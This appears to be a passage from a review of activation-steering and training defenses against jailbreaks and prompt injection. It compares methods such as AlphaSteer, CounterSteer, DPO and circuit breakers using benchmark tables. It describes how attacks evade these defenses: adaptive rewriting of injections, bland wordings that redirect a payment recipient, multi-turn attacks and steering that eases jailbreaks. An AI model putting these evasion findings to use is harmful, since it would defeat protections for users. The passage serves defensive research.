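Neither AdaSteer nor AlphaSteer looked quite as good when other researchers tested them. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected, for each of eight models, 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they made 19 variants, including rewordings, translations into French and Spanish, and misspellings. They also wrote ten harmless prompts that shared the request's structure or its harmful words. Their main comparison of steering methods uses four of the models.

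Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 1.4 | 32.2 / 0.8 | 31.2 / 2.9 | 18.2 / 1.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 17.6 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 58.5 / 23.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 15.6 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 88.5 / 34.7 | 87.6 / 13.3 |
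| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 5.8 | 73.2 / 4.2 | 87.7 / 26.2 | 65.8 / 5.2 |
| Always-on refusal vector | 95.6 / 33.2 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 |

AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both measures on all four models, but it still failed to produce a refusal for about a third of the harmful prompts on Gemma and a quarter on Mistral. These prompts were mildly disguised, and nobody had designed the disguises to defeat the steering. Some of the failures may be harmless, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker.

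The last row gives some support to the idea that steering makes milder mistakes than blocking. Always-on steering pushes the models to refuse every harmless prompt, yet they still answered between 28% and 67% of them. If a system had blocked all those prompts instead, none would have been answered. But steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 6 to 22 points when always on and by 2.5 to 10 points with AlphaSteer. Poorly targeted steering can make answers worse without causing a refusal, whereas a detector doesn't change the model's answers when it flags nothing.

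CAST had the opposite pattern. On Llama, it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but refused 29% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed these refusals.

### Steering without a gate

Always-on steering has no gate to evade, so it avoids the first term of the formula. It is hard to use against harmful requests, because the model has to follow harmless instructions from the same user. Prompt injection is an easier case, because a model reading an email or a web page for a user should treat the text as information and follow none of the instructions in it. A defense can therefore steer the model's activations in the same way on all such text.

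Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested this at Microsoft. CounterSteer finds a direction associated with following injected instructions and subtracts it from the activation of every token in material returned by tools:

h′ = |h| · (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is the strength. Multiplying by |h| restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only where the activation points. The defense requires knowing which tokens came from a tool but not which of them might be an attack.

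The table compares CounterSteer with four other defenses on one model, gpt-oss-20b. Three of the four, including PromptGuard-2, are small text classifiers. The fourth, AGRI, uses a probe to detect injections. When the probe detects one, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a prepared passage meant to keep the model from complying.

| Defense | Ready-made injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defense |
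|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

Russinovich then used an adaptive attacker that repeatedly rewrote each injection against the running, defended system. CounterSteer reduced attack success from 67.3% with no defense to 17.5% on one model, and from 73.0% to 18.8% on a second. PromptGuard-2 did little better than no defense. PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter matched CounterSteer on the hardest group of tasks, but they stopped the model from completing about half of its harmless work.

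This is some of the best evidence in favor of activation defenses, because the text filters and the steering faced the same adaptive attacker. But it is limited as a general comparison because the text filters were small classifiers, not large language models acting as judges, and the attacker had only six rounds of rewriting. The developer of CounterSteer also ran the tests.

The comparison with AGRI is closer. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI limited the adaptive attacker to a 14.3% success rate, slightly better than CounterSteer, but the model completed fewer harmless tasks. On the second model, CounterSteer was more secure, but AGRI did not reduce the number of harmless tasks completed. AGRI often failed even when its probe correctly detected the injection, because the model carried out the attack anyway. Blocking would have prevented these failures, which fall under the second term of the formula.

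In a harder test, the attacker knew the exact steering vector and its strength, and could compute how any change to the text would affect the defended model. The attacker succeeded in just 2 of 52 cases, but the search could only add text to the end of an injection.

CounterSteer did much worse when the attacker only wanted to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. A search over 24 wordings per case found a successful one in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 when the attacker wanted the model to take a different action. The successful wordings were bland corrections, while the steering direction came largely from injections that claimed authority. Even without a gate, then, the defense can miss injections that the steering direction doesn't capture. A version of the model trained to resist injections followed them in only 1 of the 18 cases, but its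 training had included the same styles of wording.

Russinovich's measurements suggest why. Probes on the injected text barely predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail (AUC 0.527), while probes at the point where the model wrote that detail into its action predicted it much better (AUC 0.824 to 0.903). But steering at that point hardly helped either, with attacks succeeding in 4 of 65 cases instead of 5, so a direction that predicts what the model is about to do may not give the defender a way to change it.

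The performance loss also depends on the task. Across five models, CounterSteer preserved 93–100% of performance on harmless agent tasks. When the steered text included the test questions themselves, gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points lower on following detailed instructions.

### Steering compared with preference training

In their September 2026 study comparing probes with text classifiers, Guan and colleagues also compared three steering methods with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones by changing its weights. This comparison is therefore between two ways of making the model itself refuse, not between steering and a text filter.

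All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and the steering was always on. The first steering method adds the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe replies. The second uses the weights of a linear probe as its steering vector. The third, flow steering, uses a small neural network trained to move unsafe activations toward safe ones, so the change it makes depends on the input.

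The numbers in the table are averages over three models. Each pair gives the percentage before and after fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless examples.

| Method | Success of a role-play jailbreak | Success of a jailbreak that discourages refusal | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 / 73.5 | 28.8 / 39.4 | 20.5 / 16.9 |
| Average-difference steering | 40.7 / 73.9 | 29.1 / 39.8 | 21.7 / 16.4 |
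| Probe-direction steering | 40.9 / 73.5 | 28.9 / 39.1 | 20.3 / 16.4 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 / 60.2 | 19.8 / 35.8 | 28.1 / 30.8 |
| DPO | 2.7 / 43.6 | 1.7 / 14.9 | 27.7 / 17.5 |

The two fixed vectors had almost no effect on the attacks. Flow steering helped a little, while DPO stopped nearly all of the attacks and refused no more harmless prompts than flow steering did. DPO lost much of its advantage after the harmless fine-tuning but still had the lowest attack success. Flow steering came closest to DPO when there was only a small amount of carefully chosen training data.

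These results seem to contradict Sheng and colleagues, whose fixed vector stopped almost every attack, but the two teams derived their vectors from different contrasts. Sheng and colleagues compared prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, while Guan and colleagues compared safe replies with unsafe ones, and a safe reply need not be a refusal. Guan and colleagues also used fairly weak steering, though making it stronger did not always make the model safer. When they quadrupled the strength, the best result for average-difference steering on the smallest model was a fall in attack success from 60.6% to 51.4%. On Llama, the same increase at one layer raised attack success from 38.8% to 61.8%.

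Steering vectors meant for other purposes can also weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more compliant, or to write in a particular data format, made it easier to jailbreak. The attackers could only send prompts and knew nothing about the steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces similar effects to interference with the model's refusal behavior and finds that the effects grow with model size. A company that steers for style or format should therefore retest its safety defenses.

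### Blocking and steering on the same alarm

Guan and colleagues also used a single detector to compare blocking with steering. They ran finished replies through Qwen2.5-32B and scored them with the rolling probe. If the probe flagged a reply, the system replaced it with a refusal, asked the model to rewrite it safely, or generated it again with stronger flow steering.

Blocking worked best. On a 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, harmless fine-tuning had raised the two jailbreaks' average success rate from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking cut it to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Since blocking stops every attack that the detector catches, the detector must have missed about 4.2/50 = 8.4% of the successful attacks. Asking for a rewrite was equally effective on this model but less reliable on others.

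Stronger steering did not consistently help, and at some thresholds it made attacks more successful. On the flow-steered version of the same model, blocking cut attack success after fine-tuning from 63.9% to 5.6%. The detector was the same in each case, so the difference came from how the system responded to a detection.

The probe used the activations of a separate, larger model, so the test does not show how well a probe on the protected model would have done. The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute, and running every reply through a 32-billion-parameter model would give that up. Text classifiers also reduced attack success when the researchers used them to trigger blocking, so the benefit did not depend on reading activations. None of the attacks targeted the detector.

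### Training the defense into the model

An older approach trains the model so that its activations resist attack without any added vector or detector. Two such methods from 2024 attracted particular attention. Circuit breakers, introduced by Andy Zou and colleagues, fine-tune a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. On harmful examples, training penalizes any similarity between the new activation and the original one:

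penalty = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

If the original activation is (1, 2), a new activation of (2, −1) is at right angles to it, so the penalty is zero. A second penalty keeps the new activations close to the originals on harmless examples. A model that starts to write something harmful should then produce a refusal or nonsense instead of continuing.

In latent adversarial training, an algorithm alters the model's activations during training to provoke harmful behavior, and the model learns to behave safely anyway. Researchers hope that a model that withstands these changes will also withstand prompts that nobody thought to include in the training data.

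In their developers' tests, both methods greatly reduced the success of attacks, including attacks absent from training, with little loss of ability. In later tests, people who spread their attacks over several turns of conversation broke models trained with either method far more often than automated single-turn attacks had. Researchers also got past circuit breakers by directly altering the vectors that represent the input text, which ordinary chatbot users can't do.

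Circuit breakers can also make models worse at ordinary tasks. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, scores on school mathematics fell from 81% to 48% on Llama, from 96% to 17% on Qwen and from 79% to 73% on Gemma, and ready-made jailbreaks still succeeded between 13% and 30% of the time. The large losses on Llama and Qwen, compared with the small losses first reported, suggest that the results depend heavily on how researchers carry out the training.

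However, training on activations can produce a defense that adding one fixed vector does not reproduce, at least on Gemma. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested whether a single direction could account for the defense its training produced. Adding that direction to the untrained Gemma model raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to only about 34%, and subtracting it from the trained model did not undo the defense.
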